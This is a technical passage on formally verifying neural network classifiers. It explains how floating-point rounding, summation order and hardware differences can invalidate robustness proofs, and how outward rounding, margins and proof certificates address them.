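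SortNet's lead at 8/255 suggests that the kind of network matters too. Its layers are built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. A label therefore cannot change if its score exceeds every other score by more than twice the allowed input change, and checking this doesn't require passing bounds through the layers. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, but this is unproven. The positive theorem shows that any such limitation must come from the networks' size or training.

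The loss of accuracy also depends on the images. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 99.25% ordinary and 98.53% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, with changes of only up to 1/255, these fall to 40.06% and 28.19%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist reaches 28.62% and 14.12% for changes of up to 1/255.

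## Rounding errors and the deployed network

These certified accuracies, like most of the proofs so far, assume that the network calculates with real numbers. But networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic too. Rounding can therefore undermine a proof, because the verifier may compute a bound that is slightly too tight, or the network may produce an output slightly different from the one the proof describes.

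### Outward rounding

A verifier can protect its bounds from its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and runs the example network on x1 = 0.0995 and x2 = 0.00102. The exact sum x1 + x2 is 0.10052, which the computer rounds to 0.101. If a verifier rounded both ends of its interval the same way, it would get [0.101, 0.101], which does not contain the exact sum. Outward rounding gives [0.100, 0.101], which contains both the exact sum and the rounded one.

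| Quantity | Exact value | Value the computer gets | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = x1 + x2 | 0.10052 | 0.101 | [0.100, 0.101] |
| h2 = x1 − x2 | 0.09848 | 0.0985 | [0.0984, 0.0985] |
| y1 = h1 + h2 | 0.199 | 0.200 | [0.198, 0.200] |

(The computer's last sum is 0.1995, halfway between two three-digit numbers. The usual rule then picks the one whose last digit is even.)

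The computer's output is wrong in the third digit, but the interval contains it. For a single operation, an interval with bounds rounded outward always contains the rounded result, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The layer-by-layer argument for soundness then extends to the floating-point outputs, provided that the interval calculation uses the same operations as the network, in the same order and with the same precision.

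Methods that rearrange the calculation no longer guarantee that the bounds contain the computer's output. With symbolic formulas, x2 cancels and y1 = 2·x1 = 0.199. This number already has three digits, so outward rounding does not change it. The bound is correct for the real-number network, but the computer's output of 0.200 lies outside it. Folding the region into the last layer can cause the same problem.

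On an ordinary processor, outward rounding adds little arithmetic, because a program can set the rounding direction in advance and interval arithmetic computes both bounds anyway. The overhead is larger on GPUs. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that replaces each coefficient in its linear bounds with an interval. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations. GPUPoly also can't use the standard matrix multiplication libraries, because they don't round in the required directions.

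### Real numbers, one fixed order, or any order

The order of operations affects the result. Suppose the three-digit computer adds 1000, then twenty 1s, then −1000. Each time it adds a 1, it rounds 1001 back to 1000, so it ends with 0. If it adds 1000 and −1000 first, it gets the correct answer, 20. An interval calculation that starts with 1000 − 1000 needs no rounding and returns [20, 20], which excludes the 0 that another computer might get by adding in the first order.

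A neuron adds up its weighted inputs in an order that the software chooses. *TAO* (2025) explains that deployed systems can give varying results because they regroup sums, merge operations and schedule work differently. A proof may therefore offer one of three guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the interval calculation needs |
|---|---|
| The real-number network avoids the region | Outward rounding |
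| The floating-point network avoids the region when it runs in one fixed order | Outward rounding, with the network's own operations, order and precision |
| The deployed network avoids the region on any hardware and in any order | Outward rounding, an allowance in every sum for the worst order, and assumptions about the hardware |

The allowance comes from a standard result in numerical analysis. If a neuron adds up n weighted inputs, rounding changes the result by at most about

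n · u · (sum of the absolute values of the weighted inputs),

whatever the order. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For a neuron with 50 inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, the allowance is about 3 millionths of that sum. Widening each neuron's interval by this amount makes it contain the neuron's floating-point value for every order of addition.

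GPUPoly is also meant to cover every order of addition, and it widens each term of a sum to the next representable number in each direction. One step per term is not always enough. In the example above, it would widen 1000 to [999, 1010]. If the verifier added 1000 and −1000 first, its lower bound for the whole sum would still be above 8, although another order gives 0.

An allowance for rounding error in addition cannot cover everything that hardware and software might do. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that some fast methods for convolutional layers replace the usual multiplications and additions with different ones. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they compute functions such as tanh. A guarantee for "any hardware" therefore depends on assumptions about how the network's operations are computed.

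Rounding can make an activation function decrease where its exact version does not. SoftSign, which computes x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic. But Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. If a verifier computed the exact values at these two inputs and rounded them outward, its lower bound for the interval between them would be 0.9375, which is too high. Rounding outward after the addition and again after the division gives a valid bound.

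Until recently, the competition's format had no way to specify which kind of arithmetic a verification problem used. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the format that requires a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, for each network input and output. It also allows a real-number interpretation.

### Wrong verdicts

Rounding errors have caused verifiers to report false violations and to miss real ones. When Wang and colleagues compared Neurify with Reluplex on ACAS Xu property 2, Reluplex returned false counterexamples for two safe networks because of a rounding bug. The earlier count of 35 violations among 36 networks may therefore be slightly too high. Running the network on each reported input would have exposed the false counterexamples.

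A false proof that the outputs avoid the region is harder to detect. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also showed that rounding can make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Even a complete verifier can fail this way because its guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

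*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a formally proven robustness checker that calculates in exact fractions. The checker bounds how fast a network's outputs can change and certifies a label if its lead over the other labels is large enough. Its proofs hold for networks computed with real numbers, but Murray found counterexamples for all three image classifiers he tried when they ran in 32-bit arithmetic. These counterexamples changed the input by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. For changes of the size researchers normally test, he found no false certificate for any test image.

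When Murray instead assumed that an attacker could alter the weights, he could refute between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual sizes of change, depending on the classifier. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals. He also cites research on networks whose behaviour changes with the order of summation or the precision. Rounding is therefore a small risk if the network comes from a trusted source and its outputs stay well away from the region, but a serious one if the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier.

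### Which verifiers allow for rounding

According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Their own rounding errors could make a bound too tight, so their proofs do not strictly guarantee even the real-number result. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations by using rounded interval arithmetic, and Neurify rounds outward after every operation. The ERAN implementations of DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding in the network as well as in their own calculations.

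Accounting for rounding in the network can greatly weaken the results. Murray developed a certification method that accounts for this rounding and compared it with DeepPoly. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, first for real-number networks and then for 32-bit ones.

| Images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | DeepPoly, real numbers | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
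| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The methods allow different sets of input changes, so the useful comparison is between the two columns for each method. Murray adds one allowance for rounding to the margin between the scores, while DeepPoly adds one to every product, and DeepPoly's allowances accumulate across neurons and layers. The 32-bit figures overstate DeepPoly's performance because Murray's comparison leaves out some of the rounding. Neither method loses any certified images with 64-bit arithmetic, but neither certifies any with 16-bit arithmetic. This is a problem because some hardware is better suited to 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

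Another option is to verify the program that runs the network rather than the network's mathematical description. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 verification problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% of the problems and incorrect ones for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Software verifiers are therefore not yet a practical replacement for neural network verifiers.

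### Counterexamples that depend on the computer

The competition allows a tolerance for counterexamples because rounding differs between machines, but applying the tolerance to the region changes the problem. In the example network, y1 never exceeds 2, so the network avoids the region y1 ≥ 2.00005. The input (1, 0) gives y1 = 2, which misses the region by only 0.00005, so it would count as a counterexample under a tolerance of 0.0001. One tool could then correctly prove that the network avoids the region while another received credit for a counterexample.

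Under the 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, the organisers run every submitted input in a fixed version of the same software. If the input satisfies its bounds exactly and the output lies in the region, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported that the network avoids the region is wrong. If the output misses the region by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still receives full points, but its answer doesn't count against tools that reported avoidance. In the example, both tools would get full points.

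This makes the scoring reproducible but doesn't resolve every case, because the fixed software also rounds and its output may fall on the other side of the boundary from the exact output.

### Margins, libraries and certificates

The simplest remedy is to require a margin between the enclosure and the region. Suppose rounding changes each output by at most E. If the real-number network's outputs always stay more than E away from the region in at least one output coordinate, the floating-point network avoids the region too. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes y1 in the example network by less than a millionth. Region D starts 0.5 beyond the largest y1, so a proof that the real-number network avoids D also covers the floating-point network. The region y1 > 2 leaves no margin, so even an exact proof for the real-number network does not show whether the floating-point network avoids it.

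The bound E has to hold for every input in the box, so it can be much larger than the errors that actually occur. Murray reduces this excess by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure some quantities that his bound would otherwise overestimate. On CIFAR-10, this raises certified accuracy from 16.96% to 27.52%. The calculation still takes only milliseconds per image, so the main drawback of the margin is the number of proofs that fail.

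The verifier can also make rounding errors, which a margin for the network's errors does not cover. To account for them, a developer can use an interval library that rounds outward in every operation, preferably one with a formal proof of correctness. Exact fractions avoid rounding but can be very slow. For the CIFAR-10 network, calculating bounds on the weight matrices in exact fractions took tens of hours. Murray's floating-point method, which tracks its rounding errors, took 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical bounds. A proof assistant checked the theory behind this method but not the Python program that implements it, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate.

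A proof certificate removes the need to trust the verifier's program. For a proof based on linear inequalities, the certificate can list the cases the verifier split the problem into and the weights that combine the inequalities in each case. A small separate program checks the result in exact fractions.

The verifier can use fast floating-point arithmetic to find the weights, because small errors in them only loosen the bound. For region A (y1 ≥ 3.5), adding the upper lines of the two hidden neurons with weights of 1 gives y1 ≤ 3. If rounding changes one weight to 0.999, the checker must bound the remaining 0.001·h2 separately. That term is at most 0.002, and the checker obtains y1 ≤ 3.001, which still excludes A.

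A certificate needs an entry for every case, so it can be very long. If its inequalities describe the real-number network, extending the proof to the deployed network still requires a margin for rounding errors. A checker also needs a precise definition of what it is checking. Roy and colleagues note that the competition's old format lacked one, which made certificates harder to develop. The new format defines the properties precisely, but ONNX, the standard file format for the networks, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute.
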